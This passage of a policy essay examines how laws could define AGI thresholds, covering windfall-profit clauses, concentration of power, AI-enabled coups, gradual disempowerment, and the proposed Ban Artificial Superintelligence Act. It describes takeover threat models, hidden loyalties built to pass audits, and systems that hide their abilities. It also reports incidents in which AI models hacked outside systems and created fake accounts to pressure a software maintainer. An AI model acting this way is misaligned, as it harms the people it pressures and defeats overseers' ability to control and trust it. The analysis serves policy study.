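| Up to 0.1% of world output ($120 billion) | 0% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% (up to $1.2 trillion) | 1% | $10.8 billion |
| 1% to 10% (up to $12 trillion) | 20% | $360 billion, on the remaining $1.8 trillion |
| Above 10% | 50% | Nothing, as profits do not reach this band |
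| Total | | $370.8 billion |

A company that earned $3 trillion in profit would give away about 12 per cent of it, or roughly $45 for each person alive. A company that earned $100 billion would owe nothing. The profit bands are set as shares of world output, so the payment also depends on the size of the world economy. If the world economy doubled and the first company still earned $3 trillion, its profit would fall to 1.25 per cent of world output and it would owe $141.6 billion.

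A clause that takes effect when a company's profits exceed 0.1 per cent of world output avoids most of the difficulties with economic thresholds. The parties do not have to define AGI or prove that AI earned the money, and auditors already check company profits every year. Saudi Aramco's oil profits exceeded that level in 2022, but Aramco would not be covered by the clause, which binds only the AI companies that sign it.

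The clause is weaker against a company that does not want to pay. Managers can move profits to a subsidiary that never signed, or spend the money on new data centres before it becomes profit. Competition also weakens the clause, because a rival that has not signed can keep everything it earns and invest more. Profits can also stay low when a company is not trying to avoid payment. Amazon reported very little profit for most of its first two decades while it took over a large part of American retailing. An AI company that did the same could become indispensable to governments and whole industries while owing nothing under the clause.

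## Defining the threshold by effects on power

A company can become hard for a government to defy long before it earns windfall profits. Some people therefore want the threshold to depend on who gains or loses power, meaning the ability to make decisions that others have to accept. OpenAI expresses the same concern in its 2026 principles, and the Sanders-Casar bill to ban superintelligence refers to disempowerment.

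People who fear that AI will upset the balance of power have at least four events in mind. One state or company could gain a lead that nobody can challenge, a few people could seize a government, institutions could stop needing human workers and citizens, or AI systems could stop needing people to keep them running. A rule written for one of these events could easily miss the others.

### A lead that rivals cannot challenge

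The literature review from the Institute for Law & AI includes the term "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough superiority to achieve "complete world domination". That threshold is far too high for a law, because nobody could apply the law once the threshold was met, and a state could do catastrophic harm without dominating the world. A more usable threshold is a lead that rivals can no longer close.

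AGI could suddenly give one state a lead over others. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, warned a US Senate subcommittee that AGI might produce a "wonder weapon", such as an exceptional ability to find and exploit flaws in an enemy's computer defences. The first state to have it could use it before others caught up.

A decisive advantage could also build up slowly. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) describes two ways a modest lead can grow. When more people use a company's AI, the company collects more data and improves the product, which attracts more users. The company can also spend its profits on data centres that rivals cannot afford. Neither process requires AI that improves itself. In RAND's simulations, some early leads faded as the technology spread, while others grew until the follower could no longer compete.

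An official may be unable to tell at first whether a country's lead is shrinking or growing. Suppose the country starts 10 per cent ahead. If the gap shrinks by a third each year, it will be 2 per cent after four years, but if it grows by half each year, it will be 51 per cent. After one year the gap would be about 7 or 15 per cent, and errors in measuring AI capability could easily hide the difference. According to RAND, the follower gains most by acting while the gap is small, which is also when the evidence is weakest.

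The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, doubts that the lead would matter so much. Its report *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) argues that a country that built AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, military strength or influence, at a lower cost than by other means, and would sometimes fail. The report adds that AGI may not arrive at one observable moment. These are good reasons not to treat a capability test as proof of a decisive advantage. They offer less reassurance about the risk, because a country might need to succeed in only one field, such as cyberattack.

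Governments would like to know whether a lead in AI will last. Participants in an exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential* wanted the US government to be able to find this out quickly. Their guesses about the answer affected how seriously they considered measures that could make a crisis with China more dangerous. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, argue that the expectation of an overwhelming and lasting advantage is driving a dangerous race.

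Publicly declaring that the threshold has been met could cause the conflict the threshold was meant to prevent. If an American agency announced that a laboratory was about to give the United States a decisive advantage, China would have a reason to sabotage the laboratory before the lead grew. A threshold based on decisive advantage is therefore safer in confidential planning than in a statute that requires an official declaration.

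### A small group that seizes power

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar start from the fact that nobody can seize a country alone. A would-be dictator needs soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse, stall or warn others. On 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Many of the troops followed orders slowly and reluctantly, and legislators got inside and voted the decree down within about three hours.

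AI could remove the need for those people. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways this could happen:

- a head of government or military commander replaces staff with AI systems that obey only that person;
- someone at an AI company builds a hidden loyalty into a system, which passes its security tests and acts on that loyalty after the army has adopted it;
- a few executives or officials keep the strongest AI to themselves and use its skill in weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking to gain power until they can take over.

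An AI used to stage a coup would have to be very good at the tasks involved, but it could be bad at most other jobs. It might never be sold, in which case economic statistics would not capture its effects. A trigger based on realised impact would be useless, because if the coup succeeded, the plotters would not enforce the law against themselves.

A workable rule has to depend on the conditions that make a coup possible, and inspectors can check several of them. They can find out how many people must approve an order to a fleet of armed drones, whether the system refuses unlawful orders, and who has access to a company's unreleased models. Davidson and colleagues recommend setting rules against misuse, auditing AI systems for secret loyalties, and giving several independent parties access to the strongest systems. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one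 supplier.

Audits are the weakest of these safeguards, because a competent plotter would design the hidden loyalty to pass them. Wider access increases the risk of theft, since criminals could steal a powerful model from any organisation that holds it. Requiring two people to approve an order has smaller drawbacks, and it would help even if the risk of a coup turned out to be small.

### Institutions that stop needing people

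*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a process by which people could lose power without anyone plotting to take it. The paper argues that economies and governments serve people reasonably well because people steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and because these institutions depend on people's work, taxes and obedience. That dependence means they have to keep people fairly healthy, educated and content.

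Companies replace workers with AI because competitors that do so have lower costs. As wages fall, people have less money to spend and less influence over what companies make. Governments then raise more of their revenue from AI profits and have less reason to invest in their citizens. If they also automate the police and army, they no longer have to worry that officers will refuse an order. AI companies can spend their growing wealth on lobbying and shaping public opinion, which makes it harder for voters to reverse these changes.

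Kulveit and colleagues support the argument with the example of rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on taxing their people. Such governments can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and tend to be less responsive to everyone else. Norway is an exception, since it earns a large share of its public revenue from oil and gas and is among the world's most democratic countries. It was a democracy before it found oil, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a change in how a government is funded. An AI economy would be a harder test because it might not need people to work, as Norway still does.

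People could also become richer while losing influence. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, and they expect high growth might hide it. Under a law that relied on the growth thresholds in economic definitions, this outcome would count as a success. Paying everyone an income from AI profits would relieve poverty but not solve the problem, since people would depend on the state for their living while the state depended less on them. In the worst case, which the paper calls absolute disempowerment, AI systems would outbid people for land and energy until many could not afford necessities.

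This version is the hardest to turn into a trigger because there is no single event to detect. Kulveit and colleagues say the tipping points beyond which people could not recover their influence are still an open research question.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that the story leaves out conflict. In Jedlička's view, the feedback in such scenarios always makes matters worse, while real societies notice what is happening to them, organise and fight back. Expectations can also change events, as when customers who wrongly believe a bank is failing withdraw their money and make it fail. Fear of AI might therefore cause political upheaval well before AI could run an economy.

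This objection is a reason to think a smooth slide into powerlessness is less likely. But whether resistance would succeed depends on when it starts. A strike works only while the employer needs the strikers, and mass protest is more effective when the police might sympathise. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that AI removes this leverage, a society that reacts late may find its usual methods of resistance much weaker. On either view, a government has reason to start measuring early.

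### AI that no longer needs people

Self-sufficient AI is one of the milestones Toner would name instead of AGI. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra defined it in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence as AI systems that could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every person died tomorrow. They would have to run power stations, repair robots, mine quartz and manufacture chips.

Companies could make AI independent of human labor one step at a time. They might automate chip design because it saves money, then chip factories because they cannot build them fast enough, then mines and power stations for similar reasons. Once all of this was automated, people could no longer stop AI by refusing to work. A hostile AI system could also kill everyone without destroying itself, which it cannot do while it needs people to keep the electricity on.

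Cotra's definition depends on deployment as well as ability. AI might be able to run power stations while people still ran all of them, so a laboratory test could not show that AI was self-sufficient. That would require inspecting mines and factories. Cotra thinks this distinction matters little in practice, because the AI industry would probably automate its supply chain within a couple of years of being able to.

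In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree about when AI will become self-sufficient. Cotra thinks this will more likely than not happen within ten years. Lee puts the chance below 10 per cent within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years. They disagree mostly about the physical world. Lee points out that robots still lack good hands, break down often and cost a lot to repair, and that much of what chip workers know is not in any textbook. Cotra expects better AI to make up for clumsy bodies and to learn the missing knowledge by trial and error, since companies would profit from training it to do so.

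Cotra accepts that full AI self-sufficiency would come late and says weaker milestones will probably be more useful for policy. One is the number of people needed to keep existing AI systems running, which Cotra guesses is tens of millions today. If it fell to a few thousand, a hostile AI would need to bribe, deceive or threaten only a small group. Lee doubts that so few people could be enough, because someone has to be on site at thousands of places, such as a mine in Chile when a machine jams.

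A government could ask chip makers and power companies how many workers they need at each stage of production and publish the total every year. Nobody seems to have mapped the whole production chain, and some answers would be disputed, since a factory may keep workers it doesn't need. But even a rough count would show the direction of change. The count would not detect an AI system that gained control while still relying on human labour, which Cotra and Lee both think is possible in principle.

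### What an official could observe

Officials cannot measure power directly, but they can collect figures that tend to change with it.

| Indicator | What a change could mean | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Market shares | One supplier can dictate terms to its customers | Leaves out AI that a company builds and uses only internally |
| Share of computing power | One company or state can train and run far more AI than its rivals | The owner may rent most of it to others |
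| Labour's share of income | Employers and tax offices depend less on people's work | It can fall for reasons unrelated to AI, and people still have votes |
| Government's dependence on a few suppliers | A company could stop a public service by withdrawing | Two suppliers may both rely on the same model |

Labour's share of income is the measure that bears most directly on gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues put it at about 60 per cent in the United States. They propose measuring AI's share of national income separately from those of labour and capital, and counting how many major corporate decisions AI makes. Those decisions would be hard to count, because a manager who approves whatever the software recommends can still claim to have decided. They also suggest tracking the complexity of legislation, since citizens can hardly challenge laws they don't understand. Some laws, such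 as tax codes, were already very hard to understand before AI, so only a sharp change in complexity would be informative.

Dependence on suppliers is probably the most useful of the four indicators for a government, because it concerns the government's own freedom to act. In 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend Starlink's satellite internet coverage to Crimea for an attack on Russian ships. Starlink's share of the world internet market was tiny, but Ukraine had no good substitute. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* likewise treats AI as infrastructure once other organisations build their routines around it and cannot replace it without serious disruption.

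An official can test whether a ministry's main AI supplier has leverage over the government by asking the ministry to work without it for a week. If pensions still go out on time, the ministry can negotiate with the supplier; otherwise the supplier has leverage, even if it never uses it. The exercise also exposes false alternatives, such as three contractors whose products all run on one company's model.

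Spending plans are easier to find, because listed companies have to publish them. IT之家's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026), citing a Bloomberg count, reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle have future commitments of more than $3 trillion. About $1.3 trillion is for leases and $1.9 trillion for other purchases. Alphabet alone had committed over $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier.

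These sums suggest that very few newcomers could afford to compete at this scale. They do not measure the five companies' share of the world's computing power, because they leave out Chinese companies, governments and everyone else. Some of the money is also not for AI. IT之家 notes that Meta's total includes consumer hardware, that Alphabet's and Amazon's totals include content licences, and that the companies report their commitments in different ways.

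The period over which the companies spend the money also matters. Nearly half of Meta's $800 billion or more in commitments is for data centre leases that have not yet begun, some of which last 30 years. A commitment of $400 billion spread evenly over 30 years would cost about $13 billion a year. The US federal government spends roughly $7 trillion a year, more than twice what all five companies have promised to spend over decades.

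A commitment is also a kind of debt, because it gives landlords, chip makers and power companies a claim on the buyer. Alphabet and Meta have already begun to spend more cash than they bring in. If demand for AI is lower than expected, the companies with the largest commitments could become the weakest. The total is also no guide to who inside a company can give orders to its AI, which matters most if the fear is a coup.

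### A concentration index, worked through

Competition authorities often summarise market shares with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared shares. Squaring gives large companies extra weight. If four companies sell AI services to businesses and the largest takes business from the other three, the index rises.

| | Shares (%) | Squares | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 40, 30, 20, 10 | 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 | 3,000 |
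| After | 70, 15, 10, 5 | 4,900 + 225 + 100 + 25 | 5,250 |

Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same index. The market fell from the equivalent of 3.3 such companies to 1.9, although four still operate in it.

Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market with an index above 1,800 is highly concentrated, so this one already was. US agencies presume that a merger in such a market harms competition if it adds more than 100 points. Here the index rose by 2,250 points, but without a merger, since there are still four companies. A company may lawfully win 70 per cent of a market with a better product. The authority would therefore treat the rise as a reason to investigate how the leader grew, whether customers can still switch and whether new companies can enter. It would look for conduct like contracts that forbid customers from using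 a rival's AI.

The index does not measure political power, because it would be the same for any product with those market shares. A company with 70 per cent of the market for wedding-planning software cannot threaten a government. In the AI market above, the company with 5 per cent might run the country's air defences and have far more political leverage than the market leader. The index also depends on how the authority defines the market, since the leader's 70 per cent of AI services might be 10 per cent of all business software.

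The index could be low when the risk of gradual disempowerment is high. Kulveit and colleagues argue that fierce competition drives companies to replace their staff with AI. Yet a hundred AI companies with 1 per cent each would have an index of only 100, which a competition authority would welcome. A coup planned with an unreleased model would not affect the index.

### Whether power can serve as a legal threshold

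A threshold based on power addresses a common fear, that someone could use AI to rule over others. Few of the people who have this fear would object to a machine that passed every exam if they were sure that nobody could use it that way. This threshold can also cover systems that fall well short of AGI. Even if Milton Mueller is right that AGI is an illusion, one general with sole control of ten thousand armed drones would be dangerous, and the drones' software would not need skills in unrelated fields such as law.

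People disagree about what counts as an unacceptable gain in power. Suppose a president uses AI to replace 50,000 civil servants, delivers services faster and wins the next election easily. Supporters would call this good government, and opponents would call it the start of a dictatorship. A regulator who had to decide whether the president had gained "excessive control" would be taking a political side, and would probably favor the president if the president could dismiss them. The regulator would also struggle to tell how much of any gain in power was due to AI, since presidents have weakened their civil services without it.

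Existing law deals with power, and courts have tested it. Competition authorities can block mergers and sue monopolists. Many countries limit what election candidates can spend. Constitutions divide authority between institutions, and most countries treat a coup as a serious crime. These laws apply whether or not AI is involved, so applying them doesn't require a definition of AGI. A drafter who worries about one company buying its rivals, or about foreign money in an election, should usually start by strengthening the existing law.

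These laws have gaps, though, and enforcing them can take years. In October 2020 the US government sued Google over its dominance of online search, but the judge didn't order remedies until September 2025, by which time ChatGPT had appeared and changed the market in dispute. And constitutions mostly bind governments, so they may not apply to a company that gains a government's powers by contract.

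The more serious gap is that these laws assume people will carry them out. South Korea's Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office four months after the martial law decree, but parliament was still able to impeach him partly because soldiers had hesitated, and an army of obedient machines would not have hesitated. Existing law also needs to require that military AI refuse orders a soldier would have to refuse, that more than one person approve its use inside the country, and that a court be able to read its records. A legislature can pass these requirements without defining AGI or measuring anyone's power.

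Rules that limit an AI company's power have to be in force while the government can still impose them. If a single company's AI runs the tax system and the court records, a minister who threatens the company with a fine has to consider what happens if it withdraws its services. If a law takes effect only after a company has become more powerful than the state, the weaker party has to enforce it. The government should therefore insist on a second supplier, and on the right to run the software itself, before it signs the first contract.

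## Writing a ban that applies before the harm

Some campaigners want to ban AGI because they fear it could kill everyone. A ban that took effect only once people were dying would be useless, so it has to prohibit something that happens earlier. Katalina Hernandez (2025), in *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, argues that many proposals fail to do this because they define AGI as whatever AI companies develop that could lead to human extinction.

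Hernandez would instead ban precursor capabilities, the abilities a system would need before it could cause the harm. The essay's examples are replicating without human help, acquiring resources on a large scale and systematically deceiving people. Hernandez wants lawyers to help work out the exact thresholds.

### The trouble with banning an outcome

Hernandez says that a rule defined by extinction cannot apply until it is too late. That is true of realised impact, but "could lead to human extinction" describes a potential impact, so a regulator could in principle act before anyone was harmed. However, the regulator would have to prove that the system could cause extinction, which nobody can test, and the company's lawyers would have a plausible explanation of why it could not. In practice, Hernandez is close to right, because there might be no conclusive proof until the disaster happened.

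The essay cites laws that already punish risky conduct without requiring a disaster or proof of bad intent. European data protection law is a good precedent because regulators can fine a company for poor security even if nobody has broken in. European product liability law is a weaker one because it holds a manufacturer liable without fault only after a defective product has caused damage. American export control falls between the two, since the government can impose civil penalties for an unlicensed export without proving intent, but a criminal conviction requires a wilful violation.

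Hernandez expects an AGI ban to copy the European Union's AI Act, which prohibits practices such as social scoring and manipulative AI. The act stops companies from selling or using such systems but not from building them internally, and it relies mainly on fines. Hernandez argues that large companies already use legal structures to achieve perhaps 80 per cent of what tax law was meant to prevent. Society can survive that much tax avoidance, but it might not survive companies avoiding an AGI ban to the same extent, especially if a model could do serious damage before its release.

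### What the nuclear thresholds really do

Hernandez models a better ban on nuclear arms control, which uses quantities that inspectors can measure. The essay's figures are broadly correct, but most of them are not thresholds at which a ban begins.

| Figure | Origin | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Zero explosive yield | Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996) | Bans every nuclear explosion, but the treaty is not in force, and "zero" is how governments read a text that contains no number |
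| 8 kg of plutonium | Inspection standards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Not a limit: a country may hold more if inspectors can account for it |
| 25 kg of highly enriched uranium | The same standards | Not a limit either, and it counts only the isotope uranium-235, so material enriched to 20 per cent reaches it at 125 kg |
| 500 kg carried 300 km | Missile Technology Control Regime (1987) | Members should normally refuse to export such missiles, but the regime is voluntary and lets them build their own |

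The IAEA calls 8 kg of plutonium a "significant quantity", roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out the possibility of someone making a bomb. It uses the figure to plan inspections. Japan lawfully stores more than 8 tonnes of separated plutonium within its borders, over a thousand times as much. Less than 8 kg can still be enough for a bomb, since the one dropped on Nagasaki contained about 6 kg.

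The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 forbids most of its members to make or acquire nuclear weapons but does not define them. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 similarly bans toxic chemicals and their ingredients for all but permitted purposes, then lists particular chemicals for inspectors to watch. A new nerve agent made as a weapon is therefore illegal before anyone adds it to a list. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 also has a broad ban but no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme in breach of it. Arms control thus supports Hernandez's call for measurable thresholds, but mainly for deciding what to inspect, since the bans themselves are worded more broadly.

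The comparison with software is weaker still. Two honest inspectors who weigh the same plutonium will get almost the same answer, but an AI system's measured ability depends on its tools, the effort setting and whether it performs as well as it can. A country needs a reactor and a chemical plant to make plutonium, whereas anyone who obtains a model's files can copy them in hours. AI researchers also keep finding cheaper ways to reach a given level of ability, while the physics of a chain reaction hasn't changed since 1968. Chips and data centres have more in common with plutonium, and Hernandez warns that policymakers left to themselves will therefore set thresholds for computing power, and that companies will learn to get round them.

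Even a well-measured limit invites makers to design around it. India and Russia's BrahMos missile long had an official range of 290 km, just under the missile regime's limit, and its makers extended the range after India joined the regime in 2016. The American ban on assault weapons, in force from 1994 to 2004, covered named models and rifles with certain combinations of features. Gun makers removed parts such as the bayonet mount and sold nearly the same rifle. A missile's range matters in a war, but a bayonet mount had little to do with how many people a rifle could kill. The precursor that an AI ban restricts has to be an ability that the feared harm depends on, or developers will remove it and leave the danger in place.

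### Whether courts could manage with vague words

In *What could a policy banning AGI look like?*, the blogger TsviBT wonders whether a vague definition would be much of an obstacle. Criminal law already depends on things nobody can observe directly. Whether a killing is murder depends on what the killer intended and believed. The authorities would presumably shut down a company founded to build a nuclear bomb long before it smuggled any uranium, even if its staff had only done mathematics on a whiteboard.

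TsviBT suggests a law might similarly prohibit conspiring to write an AGI, or paying someone whose job description mentions making one. Such a law would slow research even if people could evade it, because most researchers want to publish their work and have society approve of it.

A rule based on the developer's purpose applies earlier than any capability test, because a company can announce a plan before it has trained anything. But the company can easily evade the rule by changing the announcement. TsviBT recognises this problem and gives the example of a laboratory that says it is only making a scientific tool, good at thinking and bad at acting. A ban on stated aims would probably work best against universities and open research groups, and worst against a company willing to keep its aims secret.

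Hernandez replies that society can tolerate vagueness in ordinary crimes because it can survive the resulting mistakes. A court that confuses murder with manslaughter does a grave injustice, but it doesn't endanger civilisation. The threat of prison also keeps people well away from conduct that might be criminal, whereas a rich company can treat a fine as a business expense.

The point about mistakes is persuasive if the feared harm is extinction, but much less so if it is fraud. The point about fines depends on the bill. The American proposal to ban superintelligence allows prison sentences of up to 20 years, but heavier penalties do not make up for vague wording, because American courts resolve serious doubt about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour and can strike down a statute that is too vague. A vague ban might scare a cautious company away from harmless research and still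 let a reckless one with good lawyers win in court. Hernandez's case for precision is therefore stronger for a criminal ban than for the civil one expected in the essay.

### What it costs to stop harmless systems

A precise rule against precursors also stops systems that would never have hurt anyone. Suppose ten systems have a precursor capability and one of them would go on to cause harm. If stopping a harmless system deprives society of products and research worth 1 unit, a rule that stops all ten causes a loss of 9 units. Under a rule that applies only after the harm, the loss is the harm itself. The precursor rule therefore leads to a far smaller loss if the harm would be 1,000 units, but a larger one if it would be 5.

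The break-even point in this example is a harm of 9 units, because there are nine false alarms for each real danger. If only one system in a hundred were dangerous, the harm would have to exceed 99 units. Two people can therefore agree on what a model can do and still disagree about banning it, because one expects a worse disaster or fewer false alarms.

Tests also miss some dangerous systems. Suppose the test misses a share *m* of them, perhaps because they hide their abilities, but still wrongly flags all nine harmless ones. If the harm causes a loss of *H*, the expected loss under the precursor rule is 9 + *mH*, and the rule beats waiting when *H* is greater than 9 ÷ (1 − *m*). A miss rate of 20 per cent raises the break-even point only from 9 to 11.25, so missing some dangerous systems is a poor reason to wait for the harm.

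The nuclear inspections suggest that the precursor could trigger a review instead of a ban. Suppose a review costs 0.1 units per system, and the reviewers clear eight of the nine harmless systems and have a 10 per cent chance of mistakenly clearing the dangerous one. The expected cost is then 1 unit for reviewing all ten systems, 1 unit for stopping one harmless system, and a tenth of the harm the dangerous system would cause.

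| Rule | Harm of 5 | Harm of 50 | Harm of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the outcome | 5 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Ban, with a perfect test | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Ban, with a test that misses 20% of dangerous systems | 10 | 19 | 209 |
| Review, with a perfect test | 2.5 | 7 | 102 |

Review has the lowest expected loss for harms of 5 or 50 units, but for a harm of 1,000 the ban with a perfect test has a much lower one. When the test is imperfect and the harm is 1,000, the chance of missing the dangerous system accounts for 200 of the 209 units of expected loss. Halving the miss rate would reduce the loss by 100 units, while sparing every harmless system would reduce it by only 9. A drafter who fears a catastrophe should therefore worry more about tests that miss dangerous systems than about harmless systems caught by the ban.

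The example leaves out some things that favour waiting. Stopping a system that would have cured a disease loses more than 1 unit, and the loss from a permanent ban grows every year. A company that expects to pay for any damage will also take more care, at least where it could afford to pay, though no company could compensate anyone for extinction.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493) in September 2026. It combines a definition based on capability, one based on potential impact, and a list of precursors. The bill would also create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and pause work on the most advanced systems, which it identifies by the computing power used to train them. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that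 the pause would end once the department was staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

As Stan summarises it, the bill counts a system as superintelligent if it beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. This is well below the usual standard for superintelligence, which is "far more capable" than people. A system slightly better than people at 51 per cent of tasks would qualify, though most experts would call it AGI at best. Counting domains can also give a different result from counting tasks. Suppose a test has 100 tasks in ten domains, and four of the domains contain 70 of the tasks. A system that beats people only at those 70 tasks beats them at most tasks but in fewer than half of the domains. The bill would presumably still ban it, because the definition is met if the system beats people in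 either most domains or most tasks.

The sponsors' first summary set the bar lower. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which Sanders and Casar released on 3 September, three weeks before the bill appeared, described systems that "match or exceed" people across a broad range of domains or tasks. It also included any system that someone could easily modify to reach that level, which helps to close the add-on loophole.

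OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the same day, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). A prosecutor could have used that remark as evidence under the wording "match or exceed". The remark would be less useful under a clause that requires a system to beat people, since AGI in the ordinary sense only has to equal them. If either version became law, executives would soon stop making such remarks.

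Under the **disempowerment clause**, a system also counts as superintelligent if it can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The sponsors' summary gave overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government as an example. This clause addresses what people fear, and it would cover a dangerous system that failed at many ordinary tasks. But it has the fault Hernandez describes, because no laboratory can test the whole ability. A regulator would have to infer it from parts, such as whether the system can break into networks, raise money and keep copies of itself running, and the developer could always reply that an essential part was missing. The clause also seems to leave out a system that could only help people carry out such a plan, and the gradual loss of influence that ordinary commercial AI might cause.

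The bill's precursor clause doesn't require proof of any of that. As Del Schlangen explained in the libertarian magazine Reason in November 2026, the bill defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as one that "could lead to" superintelligence, and it lists six. Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of them. The list includes the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and to get round restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds the ability to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions.

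| Listed trait | Do the leading models of late 2026 have it? | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Automating or greatly accelerating AI research | Probably at Anthropic, disputed elsewhere | How much is "greatly"? |
| Hacking into computers | Yes | Does it cover a tool that security staff use on their own network? |
| Uplift in weapons design | Possibly: developers have said since 2025 that they cannot rule it out | Uplift compared with a search engine, or with an expert's help? |
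| Deceiving humans | Yes | Does a poker program that bluffs count? |
| Modifying its own functions | Arguably | Is editing a settings file enough, or must the model retrain itself? |

The evidence on hacking and deception comes from real incidents. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, which may bear on their motives but not on their ability. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that Claude Mythos 5 had created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer of a software project.

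Since one trait is enough, the ban would probably apply through the precursor clause in nearly every case. Courts might never need to decide whether a model beat people in most domains, because the ban would already have applied to it, or to its predecessor, for hacking or deception.

### Testing "automate or greatly accelerate"

The ability to speed up AI research has the clearest causal link to superintelligence of any trait on the list. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* explains that only thousands of people now work on the most advanced AI, and that systems able to do their jobs could add the equivalent of millions more. Those systems would help build better successors, and progress that once took years might take months.

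Patel (2026) writes in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that METR spent three months inside Anthropic investigating how far this has gone there. According to Schlangen's summary of the estimate METR published in November 2026, Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and most of the acceleration came from using AI in research. At that pace, the progress of those 19 months would take less than ten.

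A person of ordinary common sense would probably call a doubling "great", but the bill gives no number, whereas Anthropic's safety policy does. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company's threshold for dramatic acceleration requires overall progress to be twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. Automated research, rather than more computing power, must also be a plausible cause. Anthropic wrote in a filing for investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, thinks the company has already crossed it.

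Even a threshold with a number, a baseline and a stated cause therefore left room for disagreement. But the disagreement was about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold or was about to, which is far narrower than an argument over what "greatly" means.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). About 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the company attributed the unusually good results of Gemini 4 Argon to more computing power and organisational investment. The following month, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive there, said that AI that helps to build its successors was a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment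 for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). A regulator who asked the company whether AI had greatly accelerated its research might get either answer.

The bill's criterion is a system's *capacity*, however, while METR and Google DeepMind measured what had happened inside particular companies. If AI has doubled the rate of progress at Anthropic, Anthropic's models must have the capacity to do so. But a company whose models have that capacity might still see no speed-up, because it lacks computing power for experiments or because its managers insist on checking everything. Google DeepMind's report is therefore weak evidence that Gemini falls outside the ban. Google would have a better defence if Gemini failed a test of its ability to do research.

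Another difficulty is how much of the work a system must do to "automate" AI research. Schlangen argues that "automate" needs no adverb, so the bill would not require a great degree of automation. But the system has to automate "the process" of AI research. GovAI reports that by August 2026 AI systems were completing 26 per cent of Anthropic's internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months earlier. A defence lawyer could say that doing a quarter of the work is not automating the process, and a prosecutor could answer that a washing machine automates laundry even though somebody still has to load it.

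Narayanan, who doubted in earlier work with Kapoor that AGI is a milestone, draws finer distinctions in a comment on Anthropic's data. He argues that handing a task to AI is not the same as automating it, that automating tasks does not automate the whole process, and that neither guarantees faster progress. Between tasks, people still do work that nobody can specify well enough to delegate. METR's finding is strong evidence against the doubt about faster progress, at least for well-specified tasks. The distinctions are still useful for drafting because a clause could name any of these stages, and the choice would determine when it takes effect.

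Narayanan thinks the best stage to regulate is full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI in a closed loop that people no longer oversee. Casar has moved in this direction and told a podcast in November that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement would be a priority in the next Congress. The existing bill would be a poor model because, as Schlangen found, it uses the term only once and does not define it.

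A narrow bill might forbid anyone to run a system that designs, trains and deploys its own successor unless a named person approves each stage. An inspector could check compliance from the records, without measuring intelligence or the speed of progress. The weakness is that approval could become a formality. The bill could require that the person have enough time to examine each stage and state what they examined, but it could hardly make them understand it.

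### The case against the American bill and the case for it

Schlangen's main objection is that the bill would outlaw AI that people already use. The best evidence comes from the sponsors, who say in their press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get round restrictions to hack into computers. If so, the leading laboratories would be breaking the law on the day it took effect. Schlangen also points out that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Because the bill bans possession, a small firm that had downloaded an open model might be at risk of prosecution if it ignored published evidence that the model could deceive people.

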